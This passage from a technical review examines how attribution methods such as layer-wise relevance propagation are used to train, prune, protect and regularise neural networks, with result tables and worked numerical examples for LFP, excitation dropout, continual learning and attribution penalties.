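| ResNet-18, birds | 54.2 / 63.5 | 47.4 / 47.9 | 12.4 / 16.5 | 0.5 / 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.5 |
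| ResNet-18, food | 86.8 / 88.7 | 82.4 / 86.4 | 76.0 / 82.2 | 11.0 / 71.2 | 11.0 / 29.8 |

These results matter because LFP is no longer weight-scaled gradient descent with any of these functions. Weber and colleagues conclude that LFP generally still works with SiLU, ELU and tanh, at slightly lower accuracy. This is true of many of the results, but not all. With tanh on CIFAR-100, LFP scored less than half as high as gradient descent. With ELU on the bird dataset, VGG-16 trained with LFP did no better than guessing among the 200 species in any of the three runs, while gradient descent reached 69.9%.

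LFP was also 8 to 10 points behind with SiLU on both CIFAR sets and on birds with ResNet-18. SiLU is the function for which LFP and gradient descent can move weights in opposite directions, so some drop in performance is unsurprising. On the pretrained VGG-16, however, SiLU barely reduced LFP's performance.

The choice of activation function also affects how LFP compares with gradient descent. SiLU and ELU improved gradient descent on CIFAR, but LFP gained little or nothing from them. When each method uses its best activation function, gradient descent's lead grows from 1.9 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.0 to 4.8 on CIFAR-100. Weber and colleagues note that gradient descent leads by more than one point in only three of the eight settings in this comparison. Two of those three are the CIFAR tests, the only ones that started from random weights.

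With the sigmoid, LFP never did better than chance, as we would expect from a function that doesn't preserve sign. Gradient descent also failed with the sigmoid on the small network and VGG-16, so only the ResNet-18 results show a weakness specific to LFP. There, gradient descent scored 71.2% on food and LFP scored 11.0%.

### Step functions and noise

LFP's failure with step functions is more surprising, because LFP can send a signal through them and gradient descent can't. Yet LFP never scored better than chance, while gradient descent did somewhat better than chance. It did so because it could still train the networks' last layer, which was an ordinary linear one, even though it left every earlier layer unchanged. Weber and colleagues attribute gradient descent's scores to the pretrained weights in those earlier layers. That can't be the full explanation, because gradient descent also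 reached 16.0% on CIFAR-10, where the network started from random weights and guessing would give 10%.

They suspected that LFP had silenced too many neurons early in training, which cut off feedback to the layers below. To test this, they trained two small networks on MNIST, with and without a little random noise added to the activations. The first was a fully connected network with step functions in all three layers. The second was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with step functions everywhere except the last layer.

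Without noise, the share of zero activations rose rapidly under LFP in the first few training steps. It did not rise under gradient descent, which could not change the weights leading into step functions. Adding noise did not help gradient descent. Under LFP, far fewer neurons became inactive with noise, and the trained networks were much more accurate, even though the researchers switched the noise off for testing.

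This supports their explanation and shows that φ(z)/z, the multiplier that LFP uses in place of the slope, carries useful information through a step function. Training was slow, though, taking 300 epochs for the fully connected network and 400 for LeNet. The experiment also had no surrogate-gradient baseline, so it doesn't show whether LFP trains such networks better than substituting a smooth slope does. On even smaller problems, with points in a plane, LFP trained step-function networks to better than chance, but the results depended heavily on the starting weights.

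### Pruning the trained networks

Weight scaling tends to produce sparse networks. Weber and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the weights have the same size and approaches 1 when a single weight is much larger than all the others. In the two-weight example from the previous section, the coefficient is 0.15 after gradient descent and 0.31 after weight-scaled gradient descent. In every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on birds, it was at least as high with LFP as with gradient descent.

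Small weights may still matter, so a network with many of them is not necessarily easy to prune. The researchers therefore deleted growing shares of the weights in the convolutional layers and measured accuracy without retraining. They used the image sets from the main comparison and added a larger ResNet and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Before pruning, they merged each batch normalisation layer into the layer before it, because normalisation makes the size of the preceding weights arbitrary.

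They chose the weights to delete in three ways:

- **Smallest in each layer:** every layer loses the same percentage of its weights.
- **Smallest in the whole network:** some layers lose more than others, and a layer can lose so many that the network stops working.
- **Least relevant in the whole network:** the ε-rule scores every connection on the test images, and the connections with the lowest absolute totals go first.

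LFP-trained networks kept their accuracy longer as weights were removed in most combinations of network, images and criterion. Weber and colleagues included the relevance criterion to find out why. If LFP only made a weight's size a better guide to its importance, its networks would do better when the smallest weights are removed first, but not necessarily when the least relevant are. They usually did better in both cases, so the researchers conclude that LFP-trained networks need fewer weights. This is plausible, but the two criteria overlap. A connection's relevance is proportional to its weight, so small weights also tend to have low relevance.

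In a few exceptions, gradient descent produced a more prunable network than LFP did, such as when the larger ResNet was trained on birds and the least relevant connections were deleted first. None of these exceptions occurred when the researchers deleted the smallest weights across the whole network. LFP-trained networks were also slightly less accurate before pruning, which Weber and colleagues attribute to slower convergence. Gradient descent may therefore be better for users who intend to delete only a few weights.

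In the 2023 version, a LeNet trained on MNIST with LFP kept its accuracy until pruning had removed almost 90% of its weights, compared with around 70% after gradient descent. But MNIST is an easy task that needs few weights. Kim and colleagues got a larger benefit on CIFAR-100 with scaled gradients and no relevance propagation. None of the pruning tests compares LFP with such a method, and they are evidence for weight scaling, which is much simpler than LFP to implement in a ReLU network.

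### Spiking neural networks

Spiking networks are the clearest use for a method that needs no derivatives. A spiking neuron has an internal value, called its membrane potential, that builds up over a series of time steps. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the next layer, and the potential drops by the size of the threshold at the following step. Otherwise it sends nothing. Between steps the potential leaks away, keeping only a fraction β of its value:

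U(t) = β · U(t − 1) + weighted input at step t − threshold, if the neuron fired at step t − 1

For example, with a threshold of 1, β = 0.9 and a steady input of 0.4, the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.76 and then 1.08, so the neuron fires at the third step and its potential falls to about 0.38 at the fourth. If β is 0.3, the potential levels off at 0.57 and the neuron never fires. Networks of these neurons can save energy on neuromorphic chips, which are designed to do work only when a spike arrives. But a spike is a step function of the potential, so it has no useful slope for training.

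The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. Al Mubasher and Awad note that researchers have used this method to train spiking networks on tasks as large as ImageNet.

#### Handwritten digits

Weber and colleagues first compared LFP with surrogate gradients on MNIST, using a fully connected network and a LeNet. Each network received the same image at every time step, for 5, 15 or 25 steps, and its answer was the class whose output neuron fired most often. They trained for three epochs and tried eight learning rates from 0.001 to 0.8 and three values of β. They also rescaled the backward signal between layers and limited the size of the updates to keep training stable.

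LFP reached high accuracy over a wide range of learning rates. Its best accuracy on each network was slightly lower than the best with surrogate gradients. Gradient descent without a surrogate learned nothing.

On LeNet, LFP did worse than surrogate gradients with short sequences and better when β was high. Silent neurons probably explain both results. For example, with β = 0.9 and a steady input of 0.2, a neuron needs seven steps to fire. If the network runs for only five, the neuron stays silent and LFP cannot update its incoming weights, whereas a surrogate gradient can. A lower β makes silence more likely because the potential leaks away faster.

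The same build-up over time may explain why spiking networks, unlike ordinary step-function networks, did not need added noise. Even a weak input can eventually make a spiking neuron fire. Weber and colleagues also suggest that noisy inputs help, but that doesn't fit these experiments, where the image stayed the same at every step.

#### Small photographs

The second comparison used two larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 25 time steps and β = 0.9. After a few epochs, LFP overtook surrogate gradients on both networks and stayed ahead. This is the best result for LFP on spiking networks, and these networks started without pretrained ImageNet weights. However, the researchers tried only three learning rates and one surrogate curve, and the choice of curve matters. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports better and more stable results with a rectangular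 curve than with the alternatives.

That paper also reports that its spiking ResNet-19, trained with surrogate gradients, reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only six time steps. Even an earlier method it compares against reached 93.2%. LFP has yet to be tested against networks this strong, or on any spiking task harder than CIFAR-10.

Weber and colleagues also compared LFP with R-STDP, a method that needs no backward pass through the network. R-STDP is a version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Al Mubasher and Awad explain that in spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if the receiving neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds after the sending one, and weaker if they fire in the reverse order. R-STDP adds a reward that either reinforces or reverses this change.

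R-STDP trained one layer at a time and took about 35,000 seconds, nearly ten hours, to reach the last layer of the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy on the training images stayed close to chance, while LFP and surrogate gradients both learned the task in less time. R-STDP was a weak baseline, though. It ran with its default settings apart from the number of time steps, and Al Mubasher and Awad report that local spiking rules in general have not scaled as well as surrogate gradients.

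Another argument for LFP on spiking networks is that surrogate curves could be inefficient on neuromorphic chips. But LFP's backward pass also uses continuous numbers, and it has to divide by each neuron's pre-activation. The experiments all ran on ordinary Nvidia graphics processors, so they can't show whether LFP would save energy on a neuromorphic chip.

### Training time

In tests by Weber and colleagues, LFP's running time was of the same order of magnitude as that of gradient descent and feedback alignment, which also make a backward pass, though the times could still differ several-fold. The tests also included particle swarm optimisation and dlADMM, which divides training into smaller problems and solves them in turn. Weber and colleagues trained a small fully connected network and a LeNet on MNIST for 50 epochs and plotted accuracy against wall-clock time.

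Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. In the 2023 test on MNIST, gradient descent reached its final accuracy in fewer epochs than LFP did.

### House prices

Weber and colleagues tested whether LFP can train a network to predict quantities, not only classes. They trained a three-layer network on the California Housing dataset, which contains typical house prices by district. After 100 epochs with the reward based on the cube of the error, the mean squared error on the test data was 0.33. Prices are in units of $100,000, so a typical error was about $57,000.

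The network clearly learned something, because its mean squared error was 0.33, and always guessing the average price would give about 1.3. It did badly on districts listed at $500,000, but the dataset caps prices at about that level, so the true values of those districts vary widely. The researchers gave no result for gradient descent on the same network, so it is hard to say how good 0.33 is. The test shows that zero can work as the reference value for a price, at least on a simple problem.

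### A vision transformer

The transformer result is the least favourable to LFP, and probably the most important for its use in current models. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise diseases in photographs of bean leaves. They updated everything except the embeddings, the first layer, which turns pieces of the image into vectors. They trained for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and averaged the results over three runs.

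LFP improved the network and took only slightly longer per epoch than gradient descent. But it converged much more slowly and ended with lower accuracy, even though the network was pretrained and the dataset was small.

The attention rules are a more likely main cause than the weight scaling, which Adam largely cancels. LFP's attention rules come from AttnLRP, whose halving rule shrinks rewards at every multiplication in the attention layers, but not rewards that pass through the skip connections around them. Over many layers, this changes how much each route contributes to an update, and Adam can't restore the original balance by rescaling each weight's steps.

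Weber and colleagues conclude that training transformers with LFP will need better propagation rules. They did not train a transformer from random weights or test LFP on a language model, although they name large language models on devices with little memory as a possible application.

### Replications

No independent replication of these results, or follow-up applying LFP to larger models, appears to have been published by early December 2026. The version that Weber and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR is the same work by the same group, so all the accuracy figures for LFP come from its developers, usually as averages over three runs.

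The code is public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments. For ReLU networks, the most informative new experiment would compare the method directly with weight-scaled gradient descent, which should give nearly the same accuracy and sparsity if the theorem holds in practice. For spiking networks, it would compare the method with well-tuned surrogate gradients on a network that is already competitive.

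## Using relevance to mask or rescale ordinary training

Layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP) replaces the gradient. A more modest approach keeps gradient descent and uses attributions only to change the activations it works on or the size of its steps. This approach works for any network that ordinary training can handle, including transformers, where LFP did worst. The earliest methods were designed to improve accuracy on new data. Later ones are mostly meant to protect what a network has already learned or to find the parts it doesn't need.

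### Amplifying relevant features

In few-shot classification, a model sorts images into new classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. Accuracy usually drops when the new images come from a different domain, such as when a model trained on general photographs has to classify birds or cars. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to reduce this drop.

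Their method runs the classifier twice in each training step. The first run turns the features f into a prediction p. LRP then traces the prediction back to the features, and the program divides the relevances by the largest absolute value, so that every R lies between −1 and 1. The second run uses rescaled features and gives a second prediction p′:

f′ = (1 + R) · f

loss = ξ · L(y, p) + λ · L(y, p′)

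Here L is the standard classification loss, y is the right answer, and ξ and λ set the balance between the two predictions. A feature with relevance 1 doubles, and one with relevance −1 becomes zero.

Sun and colleagues argue that this discourages overfitting. If the model keeps predicting a familiar but wrong class, the features behind the mistake get larger and the loss penalizes them more. As evidence, they report that activity was spread more evenly across the network's channels after this training.

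Sun and colleagues trained three models on general photographs and tested them on four other domains. The cross attention network had the largest gains. With five examples per class, its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.6% on birds and from 41.5% to 43.9% on cars. RelationNet's gains in the same setting were all below one percentage point. They also compared their LRP method with adding random noise to RelationNet's features. With one example per class, LRP did better in three of the four domains, but by less than a percentage point.

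The method needs a reasonable classifier to explain. When Sun and colleagues trained only on the second prediction, models whose classifier had its own weights struggled to converge, because the classifier was still poor early in training and explanations of it meant little.

### Dropping relevant neurons

Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. In *Excitation Dropout*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018) switched off the most relevant neurons most often, to make the network learn alternative routes to the same answer.

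They measured relevance with excitation backprop, which starts with a probability of 1 at the right class and divides it backward among positive connections only. In a ReLU network, this is LRP's z⁺-rule with a starting relevance of 1. If a layer has N neurons and one of them receives a share q, the chance of keeping that neuron is

1 − (1 − P)(N − 1)q / [((1 − P)N − 1)q + P]

where P is the chance of keeping a neuron with an average share, 1/N. A neuron with all the relevance always goes, and one with none always stays. With ten neurons and P = 0.5, a neuron with 30% of the relevance survives about 21% of the time, and one with 2% survives about 84% of the time.

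The table gives percentage accuracy on three sets of photographs and one set of video frames, UCF101. The middle column shows results for a simpler version that replaces relevance with the neuron's share of the layer's total activation, which can be computed without a backward pass.

| Images | Standard dropout | Activation-based | Excitation dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
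| CIFAR-100 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| Caltech-256 | 28.7 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| UCF101 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |

Excitation dropout did best throughout, but the activation-based version achieved about half to nine tenths of its gain. Using each neuron's effect on the right answer added only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Standard dropout also improved when it dropped 75% of neurons instead of 50%, reaching 32.5% on Caltech-256, though excitation dropout then reached 36.8%.

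Networks trained with excitation dropout also used more of their neurons. On CIFAR-100, an average of 943 neurons in a layer of 2,048 were active, compared with 453 under standard dropout. These networks lost less accuracy when neurons were removed, just as LFP-trained networks did when weights were removed, but for a different reason. LFP makes the network rely on fewer weights, so removing the others matters less, while excitation dropout trains redundant neurons that can make up for missing ones.

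Amplifying relevant features and deleting relevant neurons both raised accuracy, perhaps because both disturb what the network currently relies on. Whether a method strengthens or removes what the network relies on may matter less than we might expect.

### Rescaling a generator's gradient

Attributions can also change the backward pass. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from g, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to each pixel. In Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues' *xAI-GAN* (2020), an explanation of the discriminator's decision changes this gradient before it reaches the generator:

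g′ = g + α · M · g

M is the absolute value of each pixel's attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is a small constant. A pixel with M = 0 keeps its full gradient and the others get a larger one, so the formula never reduces a gradient, although Nagisetty and colleagues call M a mask. They started using the explanations halfway through training, when the discriminator had learned enough for its explanations to be useful.

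The experiments tested three attribution methods, none of them LRP. Saliency maps use the size of the discriminator's gradient, LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, and DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The results were scored by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. On MNIST's handwritten digits, LIME improved the score from 1.31 to 1.21. The largest gain came when training on only 35% of a dataset of small clothing pictures, where DeepSHAP improved the score from 1.61 to 1.24. Saliency maps roughly doubled the training time on these datasets, and LIME multiplied it by more than 30.

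For a greyscale image, the saliency map is essentially the magnitude of g, so it gives the generator no new information and only makes large gradients relatively larger. Saliency still beat the standard GAN in all four greyscale tests, so some of the benefit credited to explanations may come from uneven step sizes.

Nagisetty and colleagues also claim that their method needs less data. On CIFAR-10, their LIME version scored 210.0 when trained on 20% of the images, against 214.8 for a standard GAN trained on all of them (lower is better). But they didn't train a standard GAN on the same 20%, and both scores are high enough to mean poor images.

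### Freezing the neurons an old task needs

A network that learns one task and then another often loses the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gradient descent on the new task freely overwrites weights that the old one needs. Ede, Baghdadlian and colleagues (2022), in *Explain to Not Forget*, used LRP to decide which neurons to protect:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Measure each neuron's relevance on a small set of examples from that task.
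3. Switch off the least relevant neurons, a few at a time, until accuracy has fallen by 2%.
4. Set the learning rate of the remaining neurons to zero, switch the others back on, and train on the next task.

In one test, the network learned to sort photographs of faces into four age groups and then into four others. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.4% to 18.7% after the second. With freezing, it stayed at about 63%, but accuracy on the second task was 50.0% instead of 58.2% because fewer neurons could still be trained. On CIFAR-100, which Ede and colleagues divided into ten tasks, freezing raised mean accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

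The number of free neurons limits the method. Preserving a network's ability to classify ImageNet required freezing about 73% of its neurons. In a test with ten tasks, the original MNIST and nine scrambled versions, less than 10% of neurons were free after two tasks. The final mean accuracy was slightly worse with freezing (75%) than without (77%). Later tasks could still reuse frozen neurons, which helped most when the tasks had something in common.

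Ede and colleagues describe their method as more resource-efficient than other state-of-the-art methods, but their experiments compare it only with training that has no protection against forgetting. Every network also had a separate output layer for each task and was given the identity of the current task, which makes forgetting easier to avoid.

### The relevance of a single weight

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, protect single weights instead of whole neurons, and slow them down instead of freezing them. For this they need a relevance score for every weight. LRP normally gives a connection's relevance to the neuron below it. Liu and colleagues treat the weight and the activation as equal partners in a product, as AttnLRP does with two activations, and give each of them half:

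R(w_ij) = ½ · (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The activation a_i receives the same amount from each neuron it feeds, and the bias keeps its whole share. In a language model, each weight is used for every token, so its relevance is the sum over tokens. The relevances of all the weights, biases and inputs add up to the output.

Apart from the halving, this score is the weight times the gradient. In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives R_j / z_j = g_j for every active neuron, where g_j is the derivative of the output f with respect to a_j. The derivative of f with respect to the weight is a_i · g_j. Therefore

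(z_ij / z_j) · R_j = w_ij · a_i · g_j = w_ij · df/dw_ij

The worked network from the earlier sections gives these values:

| Connection | Weight | df/dw | Weight × df/dw | Relevance with halving | (df/dw)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to output | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| h2 to output | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
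| x2 to h2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

After halving, the weights' relevances sum to 1.125, and the inputs receive the remaining 0.375 of the output's 1.5. The relevance of weights in the lower layer is halved twice, but the ranking of weights within each layer stays the same.

In a transformer, relevance only approximately matches weight times gradient. Liu and colleagues pass relevance unchanged through activation functions, layer normalisation and the softmax, which AttnLRP handles less crudely. Skip connections also combine paths along which relevance is halved a different number of times.

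### Comparison with Fisher importance

The last column of the table shows an older measure of importance, which comes from a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC adds a penalty to the loss that grows as weights move away from w*, their values after the old task:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ F · (w − w*)²

F is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log-probability the model gives an answer. For a network that predicts a number under a squared loss, F is the average of (df/dw)².

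Fisher information measures how sensitive the output is to a weight, while relevance measures how much the weight contributes to the output. The weight from x2 to h1 has half the relevance of the weight from h1 to the output before halving, but the same Fisher importance, because a small change to either has the same effect on the output. A weight of zero always has zero relevance, however sensitive the output is to it. Relevance estimates the effect of removing a weight, but forgetting usually comes from small changes to many weights, so in theory Fisher information is the better guide to which weights to keep fixed. Both are estimates, however, and may be noisy in a large model.

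### Smaller steps for relevant weights

Liu and colleagues turn relevance into a limit on each weight's step as follows:

1. Train a separate copy of the model on each task.
2. For examples that the copy answers correctly, start from the score of the predicted next token and compute every weight's relevance.
3. Compress each relevance to sign(R) · log(1 + |R|) and divide by the largest absolute value, so that it lies between −1 and 1.
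4. For each weight, average the K highest values over the examples.
5. Before training on a new task, take the weight's highest average from any earlier task, and replace it with zero if it is negative. Call the result R̄.
6. Multiply the weight's gradient by 1 − R̄ throughout the new task.

With plain gradient descent, the update is

w (new) = w − η · (1 − R̄) · dL/dw

A weight with R̄ = 0.9 moves a tenth as far as it otherwise would, and one with R̄ = 1 doesn't move at all.

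Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would largely cancel this factor if the program applied it to the gradient, as it does the weight factor in LFP. Applying the factor to Adam's finished step instead would avoid this.

Another difficulty is that the relevances come from the separate copies, but they are used to protect a single model that learns the tasks in sequence. That model may store a later task in different weights than its copy did. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that it does. When they trained separate copies of Llama on summarising and code completion, the two tasks relied on mostly different weights, but after one model had learned both in sequence, the important weights overlapped much more.

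### Results on language models

They tested the method on two collections of tasks, Concept-1K and TRACE. Concept-1K has ten tasks that test whether a model can learn new concepts. They chose seven tasks from TRACE, including financial text, meeting summaries, Python code, science questions and arithmetic. They trained all the weights of GPT-2, but for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

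The table shows the average score over all tasks at the end of training, where higher is better. The TRACE average combines accuracy with measures of text similarity.

| Method | Concept-1K, GPT-2 | Concept-1K, Llama | TRACE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.87 | 13.75 | 36.45 |
| EWC | 0.10 | 13.33 | 22.68 |
| Replay of old examples | 7.57 | 13.58 | 33.36 |
| Frozen lower layers | 6.17 | 13.37 | 33.05 |
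| Relevance-scaled gradients | 7.92 | 16.35 | 41.99 |

Relevance scaling had the best average in every column. On TRACE, the largest gains were on the first two tasks, where it scored 57.7 and 50.5, compared with 43.2 and 33.5 without protection. A model has the most opportunity to forget those tasks, so this fits Liu and colleagues' account.

The Concept-1K results fit the reduced-forgetting explanation less well. Llama also improved on the tenth and last task, from 15.6 to 17.3, and reduced forgetting can't explain that gain because no training followed that task. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues write that their method was best on nine of the ten tasks, but their table shows it alone in first place on five and tied for first on a sixth.

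The baselines were also weak. On Llama, all three rival methods did worse on average than no protection. GPT-2 with EWC scored only 0.24 on the last Concept-1K task immediately after training on it, so it had failed to learn the task. We would expect this if the penalty was far too strong, but Liu and colleagues attribute EWC's failure to poor estimates of Fisher information in language models.

Most importantly, none of Liu and colleagues' experiments keeps the same scaling and compares LRP with simpler scores, such as the size of each weight, weight times gradient, Fisher information or random numbers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether relevance found the right weights or whether slowing updates to some weights was enough.

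### Pruning by relevance

Relevance suits pruning better than it suits protection, because pruning removes weights completely. The simplest criterion, magnitude, deletes the smallest weights and needs no data, but it ignores the gradient in weight times gradient. In the worked network, the weight of 0.5 from x2 to h1 is smaller in magnitude than the weight of −1 from x1 to h2, so magnitude pruning would delete it first. But deleting it changes the output by 1, while deleting the −1 weight changes the output by only 0.5, as their relevances predict.

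Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues proposed pruning networks by relevance in *Pruning by Explaining* (2019). Their method runs LRP on a trained network, removes the least relevant units, retrains if necessary and repeats. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, removed whole structures, such as convolutional filters and attention heads, without retraining. They averaged each structure's relevance over a set of reference images and deleted the structures with the lowest averages.

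They also searched for the LRP rules that worked best for pruning, choosing separately for each of four groups of layers. This let them remove more of VGG, ResNet and vision transformer models than earlier work had, while keeping high accuracy on ImageNet. The best rules for pruning were not necessarily the best for explaining, just as the rules that give clear heatmaps worked badly for training with LFP.

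Part of the search concerned how to rank structures with negative relevance. Ranking by the signed average first removes the structures that most oppose the right class, while ranking by the average's absolute value first removes those that seem to do nothing. Either ranking can remove a useful structure if its effects vary between images. For example, a structure that adds 1 to the score on half the images and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average relevance of zero, so ranking by absolute value would remove it early.

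### Pruning language models

*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) applied this idea to neurons in language models. It removed the same share of neurons from every layer, without retraining, and did significantly better than other pruning methods in most cases. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, scored individual weights in Llama and OPT models and report large reductions in size with little loss of performance. Pruning individual weights allows more of a model to be removed than pruning whole heads or neurons, but current chips benefit less from zeros scattered through a matrix.

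The choice of reference text determines which weights the method keeps. General text lets it compress the whole model, while examples of a single task leave a circuit, the part of the network that carries out that task. To correct a model, Hatefi and colleagues compare each weight's relevance on toxic and on ordinary text, then delete the weights that matter mainly for the toxic text.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to prune. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing the final answer token, the obvious choice, gives a signal that saturates in every reasoning model tested. A likely reason is that the written steps have already determined the answer, so few components can still change it. Pruning by these scores destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely affected perplexity,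 a measure of how well a model predicts text, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the damage.

The same paper found that the effects of single neurons cancel out, so it could not localize importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons. It also could not distinguish the neurons important for reasoning from those important in general. This is a problem for any method that relies on different tasks using different weights, including Liu and colleagues' approach to forgetting. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effects of larger units directly. It masks one attention head at a time, records how much the loss on the task rises, and uses the results to adjust magnitude pruning of the weights inside each head.

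### Quantisation

Relevance can also guide quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. At very low precision, many small weights round to zero, even though a small weight can be highly relevant. Pruning by magnitude has the same problem. Ede and colleagues cite ECQx, a method that uses explanations to produce networks with few bits per weight and many zeros. More recently, *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) used interpretability to guide the compression of language models. Hatefi and colleagues note that quantisation and pruning can be combined.

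## Penalising a network for relying on the wrong inputs

Masks and scales change how a network learns from its ordinary loss. An attribution penalty changes the loss itself. Someone marks the inputs that the network should ignore, and training then reduces the attribution on those inputs as well as the prediction error:

loss = task loss + λ · attribution on the marked inputs

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty usually targets a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Ordinary testing often misses shortcuts because test images from the same source as the training data tend to contain them too.

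### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the simplest attribution, the gradient with respect to the input. Their mask A has A_nd = 1 if the network should ignore input d of example n, and 0 otherwise. With p_nk as the predicted probability of class k for example n, the penalty is

λ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

The full loss adds this to the standard classification loss and a small penalty on large weights.

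The logarithm matters for confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and changing an input by one unit changes the difference between their scores by s. If the network assigns one class a probability of 99%, the gradient of that probability is only about 0.01s, so a penalty on it would be tiny however much the network relied on that input. The gradient of the summed log probabilities has magnitude 0.98s.

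Ross and colleagues considered increasing gradients on relevant inputs as well as reducing them on irrelevant ones. They decided against it because gradients on relevant inputs should often be small when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Their main test used Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small ReLU network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to match the 96% the same network achieved on ordinary MNIST.

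The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This favours a weak penalty if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal. In their tests, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced accuracy to chance.

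### Second derivatives and what they cost

The penalty contains a derivative, so gradient descent on it needs the derivative of a derivative. In the worked network from the earlier sections, both hidden neurons are active, and the output's gradient with respect to x1 is the sum over the two paths:

g = 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−0.5) = 1.5

The penalty on x1 is g² = 2.25. Its derivative with respect to each weight on those paths is 2g times the other weight on the same path. The last column shows the weights after one gradient descent step on the penalty alone, with λ times the learning rate equal to 0.01.

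| Connection | Weight | Derivative of g² | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 3 | 0.97 |
| h1 to output | 1 | 3 | 0.97 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.985 |
| h2 to output | −0.5 | −3 | −0.47 |

All four weights shrink, and g falls to about 1.40. In a large network, a program computes these derivatives by recording the backward pass that produced g and then differentiating through that pass too. This takes extra time, and the program must keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory.

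Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, measured the cost on Decoy MNIST. The last two rows are variants described below.

| Penalty | Seconds per epoch | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradients | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |

### The trouble with ReLU

The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and the derivative of that slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The formula for g therefore depends on which neurons are active, but its derivatives give the optimiser no information about how to switch a neuron on or off, or about the jump in g that can occur when a small step pushes a neuron across its threshold. Penalising the output's gradient also gives the biases no signal, whereas penalising the gradient of the log-probabilities gives them some, because the biases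 affect the probabilities.

A more basic problem is that the gradient can be zero for an input the network uses, as it is for x2 in the worked network. With x1 fixed at 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.5 as x2 goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. The actual value of x2 is 2, where the output is flat, so the penalty on x2 and all the penalty's derivatives are zero. Training on this penalty would change nothing.

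### Attribution priors with expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, addressed this problem with a different attribution. Integrated gradients can detect the effect of x2 if the reference is well chosen, but its authors recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example. Expected gradients uses random training examples as references and a random point on each path:

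φ_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference for the worked network is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. If α is below 0.5, the derivative with respect to x2 is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If α is above 0.5, the estimate is 0. The average is 0.5, which is how much the output falls when x2 is removed. A single draw is noisy, but Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough in training, because the noise averages out over many steps.

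They call any such penalty an attribution prior, since it expresses a belief about the explanation before training starts. Their own priors do not mark inputs as irrelevant. Each one describes how the attributions should relate to each other:

- **Smoothness** penalises differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels.
- **Graph** penalises differences between the average attributions of genes that are known to interact.
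- **Sparsity** rewards a high Gini coefficient, so that a few inputs receive most of the attribution.

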